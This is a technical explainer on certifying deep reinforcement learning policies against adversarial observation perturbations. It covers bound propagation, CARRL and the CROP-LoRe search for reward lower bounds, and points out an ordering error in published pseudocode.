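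A proof for one perturbation size also covers all smaller sizes, because the perturbations of size at most 0.2 include those of size 0.1. The proof at 0.2 still covers 0.1 even if the computed bounds fail there, which can happen because CROWN may choose different slopes at each size. For the same reason, a failure at one size does not show that every larger size would fail, so bisection can miss the largest provable radius.

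The table gives the critical size for staying put in the small network, depending on how the program calculates its bounds.

| Type of bound | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Intervals, each action separately | 0.10 |
| Linear bounds, each action separately | 0.17 |
| Linear bounds on the difference | 0.25 |
| Intervals on the difference | 0.30 |
| Linear bounds on the difference, with the best slope | 0.40 |
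| True switching radius | 0.40 |

Intervals give a better result than CROWN's linear bounds on the difference because of the slope a. With a = 1, the lower line for h₂ falls below zero, although h₂ is never negative. With a = 0.5, the bound on the difference becomes x₁ − 0.2, whose minimum is 0.4 − ε, and the critical size equals the true switching radius. Slopes that minimise the area around each ReLU therefore do not necessarily give the best final bound. α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, adjusts the slopes to improve that bound.

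### Exact solvers

In most networks, even the best slopes leave a gap. An exact solver closes it by considering the two states of each undecided unit separately.

*Branch and bound* does this one unit at a time. For the small network at ε = 0.3, CROWN's bound on the difference is −0.1, so the proof fails. The solver then splits the problem into two halves, one where z₂ is at least 0, so h₂ = z₂, and one where z₂ is at most 0, so h₂ = 0. Each half also excludes the images that contradict its assumption. The minimum difference is now 0.1 in both halves, so the policy cannot stay put. If the proof had still failed in one half, the solver would have split that half again on another undecided unit. α,β-CROWN combines this kind of splitting with its linear bounds.

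*Mixed-integer programming* encodes the whole problem for a general-purpose solver. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the remaining constraints are linear. The solver searches for the perturbation that minimises the original action's Q-value minus the alternative's. If the minimum is negative, the solver has found an actual attack. Running an exact solver on every alternative action would remove from the possible-action set all the actions that no attacker can cause.

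The problem is difficult because k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. It is also NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification* cites a case in which the exact solver Reluplex took several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation for a network with 300 units. The paper's own method, CROWN, took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

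These timings are from 2018. Later verifiers handle much larger networks than Reluplex could, but their worst-case running time is still exponential. For comparison, the Atari DQN used by Oikarinen and colleagues has roughly 22,000 ReLUs, based on the layer sizes they list. A search over trajectories also has to solve the problem again at every state it visits.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

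Another approach is to limit the network's sensitivity when designing it. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. ReLUs never increase distances. If a designer also restricts the weights so that no layer stretches its input, and then multiplies the outputs by L, the whole list of Q-values has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. The difference between two Q-values can then change by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the action radius of an alternative a is

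$$r_a=\frac{Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where a₁ is the chosen action. With L = 10 and Q-values of 8, 6 and 3, the radii are 0.14 and 0.35. One ordinary evaluation of the network is enough, with no noise and no bisection.

A program can apply the same idea to an existing network by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. In the small network, this guarantees that the action won't change within an ℓ2 radius of 0.32, compared with a true ℓ2 switching radius of 0.45. In deeper networks the product can be far too large, and the radius therefore far too small, because the calculation assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by the maximum amount. Building the limit into the network avoids much of this overestimate but restricts which Q-functions the network can represent. In a game where one pixel of ball position decides the point, a policy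 may need a steeper function than a small L allows.

### Choosing actions by their guaranteed value

Certificates for classifiers show whether a decision is stable, but a policy has to act even when its decision is unstable. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds to choose the action. In their method, CARRL, the policy receives an observation that an attacker may have altered, and the true state lies within ε of it. CARRL computes a lower limit on each action's Q-value over that region and takes the action whose lower limit is highest.

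Suppose that moving up has a value of 8 that could fall by 4 within the region, and that staying put has a value of 6 that could fall by 1. An ordinary policy moves up. CARRL stays put, because staying put guarantees a value of 5 and moving up guarantees only 4. If every action's value could fall by the same amount, CARRL would act exactly like the ordinary policy.

CARRL also returns a certificate for each decision. It limits how much Q-value the policy gives up compared with the best action in the true state:

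$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\max_a\overline Q(a,\varepsilon)-\underline Q(a_{\text{CARRL}},\varepsilon).$$

This limit can be loose. In the example where the limits widen by 10ε and ε = 0.05, moving up has a value between 7.5 and 8.5, and staying put has a value of at most 6.5. Moving up is therefore certainly best and the loss is zero, but the formula allows a loss of 1. The certificate also applies to Q-values, not to the reward the policy will collect. Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the correct Q-function.

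Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle that steers around another moving agent. Because CARRL accepts a separate ε for each input, they could treat the other agent's position as uncertain and everything else as exact. As the assumed ε grew to about 0.1, collisions became rarer and the reward under attack rose. Above about 0.2 the reward dropped sharply, and at 2.0 the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal. They attribute this partly to the cautious actions, which can lead the vehicle into states unlike those in its training.

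In cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, an attack of size 0.075 reduced the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105. CARRL with an assumed ε of 0.1 restored it to 200. The networks in these two tasks were very small, with two layers of 64 units for the vehicle and two layers of 4 units for the cart. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for the vehicle and from 0.24 to 0.68 for the cart.

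The researchers also tested CARRL on Pong, but without bound propagation. The attacker could only move the ball down by a few pixels, so CARRL evaluated the network at every possible ball position. The experiment supports the decision rule but does not show that bounds are tight enough on an Atari network.

For the vehicle, Everett and colleagues compared their fast bounds with tighter ones from a linear program. For ε below 0.1, both led to the same action more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging for CARRL but is little evidence that the fast bounds give accurate radii. CARRL's choice of action depends only on how the lower limits rank, so looseness that affects all actions equally does no harm there, but it makes every calculated radius smaller.

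### The share of certified actions

Zhang and colleagues use bound propagation to measure how stable a policy is over a whole game. Their *action certification rate* is the share of actions during play that provably stay the same under any perturbation of size at most ε. At each state, a program computes an upper limit on how much each alternative action's Q-value can exceed the chosen action's. The chosen action is certified if none of these limits is above zero.

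Oikarinen and colleagues measured this rate at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 1/255 for three kinds of DQN. BankHeist is a game about robbing banks in a maze.

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' training with bounds | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 60.2% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' training with bounds | 89.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |

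Zhang and colleagues' own figure for RoadRunner is lower, at 47.5%.

Bound propagation certified nothing for the ordinary network. Results for classifiers suggest that this is typical. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, CROWN's average ℓ∞ radius was 0.0017, less than half of 1/255. Bound propagation generally gives useful radii only for networks trained for it. Both robust methods in the table compute bounds during training and penalise the network when the bounds for different actions come too close or overlap.

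Tighter bounds do not always improve this training. Oikarinen and colleagues' method scored about 44,500 on RoadRunner with interval bounds, but only 35,200 with tighter bounds that take more computation. Zhang and colleagues' method, however, needs tighter bounds on harder games. It scored zero on BankHeist when Oikarinen and colleagues ran it with interval bounds alone.

The rate is based on a yes or no for each state at one chosen ε, so it does not show how close the policy is to changing its action. On Pong, the policy with 100% of its actions certified at 1/255 lost almost every point under an attack of size 5/255, averaging −19.75, while the policy with 89.4% certified scored a perfect 21. The critical size for each state would show how far its guarantee extends beyond 1/255.

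### Bound propagation or smoothing?

The two ways of computing radii differ in most practical respects.

| | Bound propagation | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Holds with a chosen probability |
| Policy it covers | The original network | The smoothed policy |
| Access to the network | All the weights | Outputs only |
| Norm | Any ℓp norm | ℓ2, with Gaussian noise |
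| Larger networks | Bounds usually become looser | Same formula, slower evaluations |

Bound propagation can require much less computation than smoothing. According to Zhang and colleagues, computing interval bounds takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary evaluation of the network, and the tighter bounds they use in training take a few times as much. Finding the radii of five alternative actions with ten bisection steps each takes at most 50 such calculations, equivalent to a few hundred evaluations, compared with 10,000 for smoothing. Full CROWN bounds take longer because the computation time grows with the cube of the layer width.

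The choice of norm matters because converting a certificate from one norm to another weakens it greatly. On an 84 by 84 pixel image, an ℓ2 certificate covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1/255 only if its radius is at least 0.33. With 10,000 samples, smoothing can reach that radius only if σ is at least 0.15, which is far too much noise for most Pong policies. For these policies, smoothing cannot reproduce the ℓ∞ guarantee that Zhang and colleagues obtained with bounds. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.004. A program that needs an ℓ2 radius should therefore run bound propagation with the ℓ2 norm from the start.

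Bound propagation is the natural choice for a policy trained with certified bounds, especially against small changes to every pixel. It gives a firm guarantee for the policy that will run. Smoothing is more useful when the weights are secret or the bounds are too loose to certify anything, if the policy still plays well when noise is added.

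## How do the radii become a search over whole trajectories?

Smoothing and bound propagation each give a list of action radii for a single state. To bound the total reward, a program must also find which sequences of actions an attacker might cause over a whole game, and what each sequence earns. Wu and colleagues do this with a search algorithm, CROP-LoRe, which starts with the game the policy plays when nobody interferes and adds other games as the perturbation size grows.

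### The tree for one perturbation size

For a single value of ε, the program builds a *search tree* whose root is the game's starting state. From each state, it adds one branch for every action in the possible-action set, leading to the state that action produces. A state's depth in the tree is its time step. One branch per action is enough in a deterministic environment, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. A path ends in a *leaf* when the game is over or the path reaches the horizon H.

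Every path from the root to a leaf is a complete game with a known total reward. The lowest of these totals is the reward bound for ε.

Suppose a game lasts two moves, and the policy can play A or B on each move (all numbers are invented). Without an attacker, it always plays A.

| State | Action chosen | Action radius of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0.10 |
| After A | A | 0.30 |
| After B | A | 0.05 |

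The total rewards are 5 for playing A twice (AA), 1 for AB, 4 for BA and 2 for BB.

At ε = 0.20, B is possible at the start, because its radius there is 0.10. It is also possible after B, but not after A, where its radius is 0.30. The tree therefore has three leaves, AA, BA and BB, and the reward bound is 2.

The program cannot save work by following only the branch that looks most harmful at each state. Oikarinen and colleagues used a shortcut of this kind to calculate the pessimistic reward for RoadRunner, taking the possible action with the lowest Q-value at each step. Suppose that the Q-values in the two-move game are the rewards the policy would get by playing as well as possible from then on. At the start they are 5 for A and 4 for B. At ε = 0.30, where every action is possible, the shortcut plays B, the lower-valued action, then plays B again and ends with a reward of 2.

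But AB earns only 1. The shortcut misses this game because A is the better first move only if the attacker doesn't change the next move, and Q-values are calculated on that assumption. Following one path quickly indicates how badly things could go, but doesn't give a lower bound.

### Raising the perturbation size

CROP-LoRe builds one tree and keeps extending it. Building a separate tree for ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on would repeat most of the work and would not locate exactly where the bound drops. CROP-LoRe stores the branches it has not yet followed in a *priority queue*, a list from which it always takes the entry with the smallest key. Here the key is the action radius.

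The search works as follows:

1. Set ε to 0 and start at the root.
2. At the current state, compute the radius of every action. The chosen action has radius 0. Follow every action whose radius is at most ε, and put the others in the queue. Each queue entry contains the state, the action, its radius and the reward collected so far.
3. Repeat step 2 at each new state until all the followed paths have ended. Record the lowest total reward found so far as the bound for ε.
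4. Take the entry with the smallest radius from the queue and raise ε to that radius. Return to the stored state, take the stored action and continue from step 2.
5. Stop when the queue is empty or when ε reaches a limit chosen in advance.

Within each round, the search is *depth-first*, meaning it follows one path to its end before returning to the last state with an unexplored branch. The program only has to play the game and go back to earlier positions. Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't need a formula for the rules of the game.

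In the two-move game, the program first plays AA at ε = 0 and gets a reward of 5. While playing, it queues B as the first move, with radius 0.10, and B after A, with radius 0.30.

The smallest queued radius is 0.10, so ε rises to 0.10 and the program plays B as the first action. In the next state, the policy chooses A, and B has a radius of only 0.05. Both actions are possible at the current ε, so the program follows both immediately. BA earns 4 and BB earns 2, so the lowest reward is now 2.

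The only entry left in the queue is B after A. The program raises ε to 0.30 and plays AB, which earns 1. The queue is then empty.

| Perturbation size | Possible games | Reward bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | AA | 5 |
| From 0.10 up to 0.30 | AA, BA, BB | 2 |
| From 0.30 | AA, AB, BA, BB | 1 |

The program played each of the four games once. Building a separate tree for each row would have taken eight games.

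The round at ε = 0 can include more than one game, because smoothing can give an alternative action a radius of zero. The bound at ε = 0 can then be lower than the reward the policy earns without an attacker. Wu and colleagues describe the two as equal, which is correct if the samples separate the chosen action from every alternative at every state of the game without an attacker.

### Why only some perturbation sizes matter

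The program needs to examine only a finite number of values of ε, because the tree changes only when ε reaches the radius of a queued action. Between two consecutive radii, the same actions are possible in the same states, so the tree and its lowest reward stay the same.

It is easy to count how many radii there can be. With |A| actions and a horizon of H steps, the policy acts in at most 1 + |A| + … + |A|^(H−1) states of the tree, and each of them has |A| − 1 alternative actions. The total number of radii is therefore at most

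$$(|A|-1)\,(1+|A|+\dots+|A|^{H-1})=|A|^H-1.$$

The number of radii is finite, but in long games there are far too many to work through without shortcuts. The two-move game has 2² − 1 = 3 radii (0.10, 0.30 and 0.05).

Only 0.10 and 0.30 are critical. The radius of 0.05 belongs to the state after B, and an attacker can't get the game into that state with perturbations smaller than 0.10. A list of all the radii would therefore include sizes that aren't critical. The search skips these because it computes a state's radii only when it reaches that state, and by then ε has already passed them.

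Raising ε adds games to the tree and never removes any, so the lowest reward can fall but cannot rise. The bound is constant between critical values of ε and may drop at each of them.

The staircase stays level at many critical values, because the new games have scores at least as high as the worst one found before. Suppose a policy scores 3 points without an attacker, in a game that awards only whole points and never deducts any. The staircase then has at most three drops, to 2, 1 and 0, even if the search passes thousands of critical values.

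An operator can also read the staircase in reverse, starting from a required reward and finding the perturbation size at which the bound falls below it. In the two-move game, the bound falls below 2 at a size of 0.30, so the policy earns a total reward of at least 2 against every attacker limited to smaller perturbations.

### An error in the printed pseudocode

In their prose, Wu and colleagues describe the search in the order given above, where they raise ε, explore all the new games and then take the lowest reward as the bound for the new ε. Their pseudocode for CROP-LoRe uses a different order. It takes the entry with the smallest radius r from the queue and looks up the next smallest radius r′. It then stores the current lowest reward under r before exploring the games that begin with the entry it took. While exploring, it follows every action with a radius of at most r′, not r.

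The table shows what the pseudocode does in the two-move game.

| Entry taken | Limit for the exploration | Value stored | Games explored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (round at ε = 0) | 0 | None | AA |
| B at the start, r = 0.10 | 0.30 | 5, under 0.10 | BA, BB |
| B after A, r = 0.30 | None, as the queue is empty | 2, under 0.30 | AB |

The value stored under 0.10 is 5, which excludes games that begin with B. It is a valid bound only for ε below 0.10, but Wu and colleagues apply each stored bound from its own ε up to the next one. With the values in the table, this would guarantee a reward of 5 at ε = 0.20, where the attacker may be able to reduce the reward to 2.

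The stored values are sound if each one applies to values of ε below its key. When the program takes an entry with radius r from the queue, every unexplored game branches off at a queued action with a radius of at least r, so none of those games is possible at an ε below r. With this reading, the pseudocode gives the correct bounds of 5 for ε below 0.10 and 2 for ε from 0.10 up to 0.30.

It never stores the final bound of 1, because the loop ends as soon as the queue is empty. An implementation also needs a rule for the last entry, since there is no next radius to look up.

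Using r′ as the limit causes a milder problem: the bound is valid but can be lower than it needs to be. Suppose the radius of B after B is 0.20 instead of 0.05. The correct staircase then has four levels: 5 below 0.10, 4 from 0.10, 2 from 0.20 and 1 from 0.30. The pseudocode explores the games beginning with B with a limit of 0.30, so it plays BB straight away. It then gives a bound of 2 for the whole range from 0.10 to 0.30, although the correct bound between 0.10 and 0.20 is 4.

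Both problems disappear if the program uses r as the limit and, after the exploration, stores the lowest reward with r as its key. The result of the first round is stored with key 0. If several entries have the same radius, each exploration overwrites the stored value, and the last value is correct. For the original two-move game, the output is then 5 at ε = 0, 2 at ε = 0.10 and 1 at ε = 0.30, and each bound holds from its own ε up to the next.

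This is probably what Wu and colleagues intended, because their prose sets the new ε to the radius of the entry taken from the queue. *COPA* (2022), which adapts the search to attacks on a policy's training data, also describes raising the threshold, exploring the new games and then taking the minimum. The code that produced the published results may well use this order too. If it follows the pseudocode instead, each bound extends one critical value too far, which is a small error unless the critical values are far apart.

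### The largest radius along a path

A game is possible at a given ε only if every action in it is possible at that ε. It therefore becomes possible at the largest action radius along its path. Write ρ(s, a) for the action radius of a in state s, with ρ = 0 for the chosen action. For a game τ that passes through states s₀, s₁, … with actions a₀, a₁, …, let

$$c(\tau)=\max_t\,\rho(s_t,a_t).$$

The game is in the tree exactly when c(τ) ≤ ε. If G(τ) is its total reward, the reward bound is

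$$B(\varepsilon)=\min\{\,G(\tau): c(\tau)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

For the two-move game this gives the following values.

| Game | Radii along the path | Largest radius | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AB | 0, 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| BA | 0.10, 0 | 0.10 | 4 |
| BB | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |

The last two columns show the whole staircase. BB has one more changed action than BA but doesn't need a larger perturbation size, because an attacker who can perturb the observation by 0.10 at one step can do so again at the next.

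In graph theory, finding a route whose worst link is as good as possible is a *bottleneck path problem*. For example, a lorry driver avoiding steep hills might choose the route whose steepest hill is the least steep, however long the route is. The standard method for shortest paths also solves this problem if it tracks the largest link on each route instead of the sum of the links. It always extends the route with the smallest value so far. CROP-LoRe explores games in the same order, so it reaches each game at the smallest ε that makes it possible.

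The search differs from the textbook problem in having no single destination. For every reward x, it has to find the smallest ε at which some possible game earns x or less:

$$\min\{\,c(\tau): G(\tau)\le x\,\}.$$

The search also has to keep more than one path to the same state. Suppose that two paths reach the same state at the same time step. The first has a largest radius of 0.1 and a reward of 3 so far, and the second has a largest radius of 0.2 and a reward of 1. A search that only minimized the largest radius could discard the second path. This search needs both, because the second path may lead to the lowest total reward once ε reaches 0.2.

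The maximum also shows how the small-radius states in Pong could be dangerous. Suppose the policy would miss the ball after either one changed move just before the ball arrives, with a radius of 0.15, or 30 changed moves while the ball is far away, each with a radius of 0.02. The late change becomes possible at ε = 0.15, but the 30 early changes are already possible at ε = 0.02. The bound therefore drops at ε = 0.02, because the number of changes makes no difference.

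This assumes that the attacker gets a new perturbation budget at every step. If a single ℓ2 budget covered the whole episode, the squares of the perturbation sizes would add up. BB would then need a budget of at least √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.112, and the 30 early changes in Pong would need about 0.11 instead of 0.02. Finding the smallest budget for a given reward would become a shortest-path problem, with the squared radii as edge lengths.

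### Why no attack can do worse

The proof that B(ε) is a lower bound requires only that the possible-action set Γ_ε(s) at state s contain the policy's action at that step under any attack of size ε. *COPA* uses this property as the definition of a possible-action set.

Take any attack whose perturbations satisfy ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step. The attacked game starts at the root of the tree. Now suppose that at time t it is in a state s_t that belongs to the tree. The policy takes the action

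$$a_t=\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\in\Gamma_\varepsilon(s_t),$$

and the tree has a branch for every action in Γ_ε(s_t). Because the environment is deterministic, this branch leads to the same next state as the attacked game, so s_{t+1} also belongs to the tree. Repeating the argument for each step shows that the whole attacked game is a path from the root to a leaf. Its total reward cannot be lower than the lowest reward among the leaves, and therefore

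$$J_\varepsilon(\pi)\ge B(\varepsilon).$$

The argument holds however the attacker chooses the perturbations. The attacker may know the network's weights, react to everything that happens in the game and plan many moves ahead. For instance, it may cause a harmless change now to reach a state where the policy is easier to mislead.

The search also does not depend on how the program obtained the possible-action sets. Wu and colleagues use smoothing, but with radii from bound propagation, the same search would give a bound for the original network. Because the program does not remove branches, the search only requires that an action in a possible-action set stays there as ε grows. Giving each action a single radius ensures this. For bound propagation, that radius can be the largest perturbation size at which the program has ruled out the action, since a proof for one size covers all smaller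 ones.

### Why the true worst reward may be higher

The tree contains every game that an attacker can cause, but it may also contain games that no attacker can cause. If one of these has the lowest reward, the bound is lower than the true worst-case reward.

One cause is a radius that is too small. Suppose that making the policy play B after A takes a perturbation of 0.50, but the computed radius is 0.30. The bound then falls to 1 at ε = 0.30, while the true worst reward stays at 2 until ε = 0.50. If no perturbation can make the policy play B there, the bound still falls to 1 at ε = 0.30, but it never becomes exact again.

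How much an error in a radius matters depends on where it is. The bound is a minimum, so a single action that the program fails to rule out can determine it. Other errors have no effect. In the two-move game, for example, the radius of B after B could be anything from 0 to 0.10 without changing the staircase. This makes it hard to judge a reward bound by the average quality of the radii. An error early in the game is more likely to lower the bound, because it adds a whole subtree of states that the attacked game would never visit, and one bad outcome among them is enough.

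The other cause is a combination of actions that are possible individually but not together. This does not happen under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues, because the attacker chooses a new perturbation at every step and the policy's action depends only on the observation at that step. An attacker who can cause each action on a path can therefore cause all of them in turn. If the possible-action sets contained only actions that attackers can cause, the bound would equal the true worst-case reward.

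When the perturbations at different steps depend on one another, the search can combine actions that no single attack could cause. For example, an attacker might stick a transparent film with a fixed pattern on a robot's camera, so that the same δ applies at every step. If every pattern that makes the policy play B first leaves it playing A second, the game BB never occurs. The true worst reward at ε = 0.10 is then 4, but the search still returns 2.

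A similar problem can occur when a policy observes the last four frames, as is common for Atari games. If the attacker can alter each frame only once, when it first appears, the alteration stays in the observation for the next three steps. A change that causes the desired action now may therefore prevent the desired action two steps later. The search still gives a valid bound if ε limits the change to all four frames together, but it allows the attacker more freedom than the attacker really has.

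Attacks on training data link the steps even more tightly. In *COPA*, the attacker alters the data once, before training, and this alteration has to cause every changed action in the game.

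## What keeps the search from growing out of hand?

Wu and colleagues' Atari searches cover 200 time steps. If two actions are possible at every step, the search tree has 2²⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to play through.

The tree is much smaller at small perturbation sizes, because most states have only one possible action. Its size depends on how many steps of a game have a second possible action and when those steps occur. The table assumes 200-step games in which a few steps have two possible actions and the rest have one.

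| Steps with two actions | Paths | States if these steps come last | States if they come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 226 | 6,271 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,213 | 195,583 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32,952 | 6.1 million |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 190 million |

Early branching costs more because the program has to play almost a whole game for every new path.

### How many states a search can afford

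Wu and colleagues' searches took from a few hours to four or five days, and smoothing each state took 2 to 9 seconds. If smoothing takes up nearly all of that time and the program handles one state at a time, the longest searches covered roughly 40,000 states (four days at 9 seconds each) to 200,000 (five days at 2 seconds each). A three-hour search would cover 1,200 to 5,400 states, including the 200 in the game without an attacker.

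The table shows that ten early branching steps are enough to use up the largest of these budgets. Bound propagation might be about 30 times as fast as smoothing, but that speedup would allow only five more early branching steps.

Wu and colleagues give the running time of CROP-LoRe as

$$O\big(H\,S\,(\log S + A\,T)\big),$$

where S is the number of explored states, A the number of actions and T the time for smoothing. The term log S is the cost of a priority-queue operation, and A·T is the cost of finding the radii at one state. They do not explain the factor H, but it presumably allows for the same state turning up at different time steps.

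In practice T is much larger than log S, which for 200,000 states is about 18 elementary operations and takes far less than a millisecond. The factor A is an overestimate, since one evaluation of the Q-network returns the values of all the actions. The factor H is also an overestimate if the program saves each state's radii, because the radii do not depend on the time step.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that S in the formula can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state, and that the search is unsuitable for large action sets or long horizons. They shortened the horizon to 10 steps for CartPole and a driving simulation called Highway. Highway has five actions, so even 10 steps allow up to 5¹⁰ paths, nearly ten million.

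They also suggest that a method may have to explore every possible state if it assumes nothing about the game. This is true of a program that can only play the game forward, because any state it has not visited could contain a large loss. The program needs more information about the game to skip a state safely.

### The order of exploration

The priority queue avoids repeated work by visiting only critical values of ε, but it does not shrink the tree for the largest ε. Without pruning, computing every bound up to ε = 0.2 visits the same states as computing the bound at 0.2 alone.

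Because the search is depth-first, the program has a complete total reward to use for pruning after only 200 steps. A breadth-first search explores all the states at one time step before moving to the next, so it would have no total reward from a full-length game to compare with until it reached the horizon.

Depth-first search also saves memory, since it stores only the current path and the untried branches along it. *Efficient Tree Generation for Globally Optimal Decisions under Probabilistic Outcomes* (2025) uses it in a planning algorithm for this reason. CROP-LoRe benefits less because its queue also holds every action that is not yet possible. With six actions and 200,000 states, the queue could grow to a million entries. That is manageable if each entry is a saved game instead of an image, because an Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory.

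The order in which the search tries actions within a state also affects how much it can prune, which is why chess programs sort their moves. The pseudocode of Wu and colleagues tries the possible actions in the order they are listed. Starting with the action that looks most harmful would usually produce a low total sooner and allow more pruning.

### Pruning

Let R be the reward collected on the way to a state, and let m be the lowest total of any game finished so far. CROP-LoRe abandons the branch if R ≥ m. Write F for the reward that the rest of the game will bring. If no reward in the game is ever negative, then F ≥ 0 and

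$$R+F\;\ge\;R\;\ge\;m,$$

so no game that passes through this state can lower the minimum.

The argument fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose m is 2 and a path has earned 3 but will later lose 5, for a total of −2. A program that pruned this path would wrongly report a bound of 2.

The rule has a general form that works for any rewards. If L(s, t) is a number that F provably cannot fall below, the program can prune whenever

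$$R+L(s,t)\ge m.$$

For games without negative rewards, L = 0. If the policy can lose at most 1 point per step, L = −(H − t) is valid but nearly useless in Pong, because with 100 steps left it allows for a loss of 100 points. Knowledge of the game gives a better limit. If at least 40 steps must pass between two lost points, the policy can lose at most three points in 100 steps, so L = −3.

Adding 1 to every reward makes the rewards in Pong non-negative but does not improve pruning. In games of equal length, it leads to the same pruning decisions as L = −(H − t). If the games differ in length, it can also change which game is worst, because a longer game collects more of the added points.

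Wu and colleagues changed the game's scoring so that losing a ball carries no penalty. They say they did this for Freeway, but Freeway has no balls, so they probably mean Pong. They argue that the new scoring still respects the goal of the game, and it does reward winning points. But the certificate then bounds the number of points won, not the difference in score, so an attack that makes the policy concede more points without winning fewer does not lower the bound.

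Pruning remains valid as ε rises. Every game through the abandoned state has a total of at least m, and raising ε never removes a game from the tree, so the reward bound at larger perturbation sizes cannot exceed m. The program therefore never has to return to an abandoned branch or queue the actions that would have become possible there.

How much work pruning saves depends on when the rewards arrive. If m is 2 in a game that awards single points, the program must follow every path until the policy has scored twice. In CartPole the policy earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, so a path's reward reaches m only after the path has lasted as long as the worst game found so far. Pruning then removes only the ends of games, which may be why Wu and colleagues cite the dense rewards as their reason for the short horizon. Once m is 0 in a game without negative rewards, every remaining branch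 can be pruned and the search ends.

An operator who needs only a yes or no can prune more paths. To find out whether the policy is guaranteed at least 3 points at ε = 0.1, the program can set m = 3 from the start and abandon every path that reaches 3 points. It can stop as soon as it finds a game that ends with fewer than 3.

The planner in *Efficient Tree Generation* prunes in a related way, removing actions that cannot contribute to further reward. A certificate could use the same information to skip continuations. If no sequence of actions can change the score before the horizon, all continuations have the same total, so the program can record R without playing them. On Freeway, this would apply whenever the chicken has too few steps left to cross the road.

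### Merging paths that meet

Different paths often lead to the same state. For example, moving the paddle up and then down can leave it in the same place as moving it down and then up. *Memoisation* stores the results for each state, so the program does not explore the same continuation twice.

Exploring each distinct state only once can greatly shrink the search. Suppose both moves are possible at every step, each shifts the paddle by one position, and nothing else in the game changes. After t steps there are 2ᵗ paths but only t + 1 paddle positions. Over 200 steps, the program has to explore 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 states instead of about 10⁶⁰. At 2 to 9 seconds per state, this takes about 11 to 50 hours.

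For a merge to be valid, the two paths must have identical futures. The key under which the program stores a state must therefore include:

- The complete state of the game. A single image is not enough, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.
- The time step, because the horizon leaves fewer steps to a path that arrives later.
- Everything the policy remembers, such as earlier frames.

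The reward collected so far need not be part of the key, but the program has to store it. Suppose one path has already reached the state with a reward of 3. If a second path arrives with 3 or more, the program can discard it, because every continuation would give a total at least as high as the first path's. If the second path arrives with 1, the program must explore the continuations again. A program that discarded every later arrival would miss the lower totals and report a bound that is too high.

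The memoisation key does not need to include the perturbation size ε either, provided that the program stores only the reward so far. CROP-LoRe raises ε as it searches, so any earlier path to the same state was possible at the same ε or a smaller one, and the queue still holds that path's unexplored branches. Another version of memoisation stores the lowest reward still to come from each state. That value depends on ε, because it can fall when a larger ε makes more actions possible. It is also unreliable if pruning cut short the exploration of that state.

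The program can keep the action radii in a second cache. They depend only on the policy's input, so the program can reuse them whenever the same input recurs, regardless of the time step or the reward so far.

Wu and colleagues mention memoisation in one sentence but do not say what their key contains. Their pseudocode has no step that looks up a stored state, so it is unclear how much the technique saved in their experiments. Memoisation seems well suited to Freeway, because the cars move in the same way whatever the chicken does. At a given time step, the states therefore differ in little more than the chicken's position, the score and any delay after a collision. In Pong, paths can merge while the ball is far away, but those with different paddle positions separate when the ball hits the paddle, because the rebound angle depends on where it hits.

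Other verification tools routinely merge states. *COOL-MC* (2026) checks a policy for managing a hospital's stock of blood platelets. The program starts from an initial state and adds only the states that the policy can reach, which can be far fewer than the full set. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to medical treatment. Neither case has an attacker, so the policy takes one action in each state. With an attacker, the program would have to add the successors of every action the attacker could cause, and it would leave out fewer states as ε grows.

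Policies with an internal memory of continuous numbers are much harder to handle, because two paths that reach the same game state almost never leave the same numbers in memory and so can almost never be merged. Rounding the numbers to a finite set of values doesn't help much. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods scale exponentially with memory size and work only for small networks.

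When the radii come from smoothing, the search could in principle merge states that are similar but not identical. If two observations are a distance d apart, the transformed value of each action differs by at most d between them, and so does each action radius. The program could therefore subtract d from the radii stored for the first observation and use the results for the second without smoothing it.

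On images, the subtraction usually leaves no positive radius. Two images that differ by 0.2 in just four pixels are already an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 apart, while at σ = 0.03 no radius can exceed about 0.07. The idea is more promising for policies that observe only a few numbers, as in CartPole. In either case it saves only the smoothing, because the futures of two similar states can still differ and the program has to follow both.

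### Skipping frames and using attacks

Wu and colleagues also suggest using knowledge of the game to skip uneventful frames. In Pong, the ball's horizontal speed is known, so the program could treat the ball's flight from one paddle to the other as a single step.

This is safe only if the program accounts for how an attacker can change the moves during the flight. Otherwise the bound could be too high.

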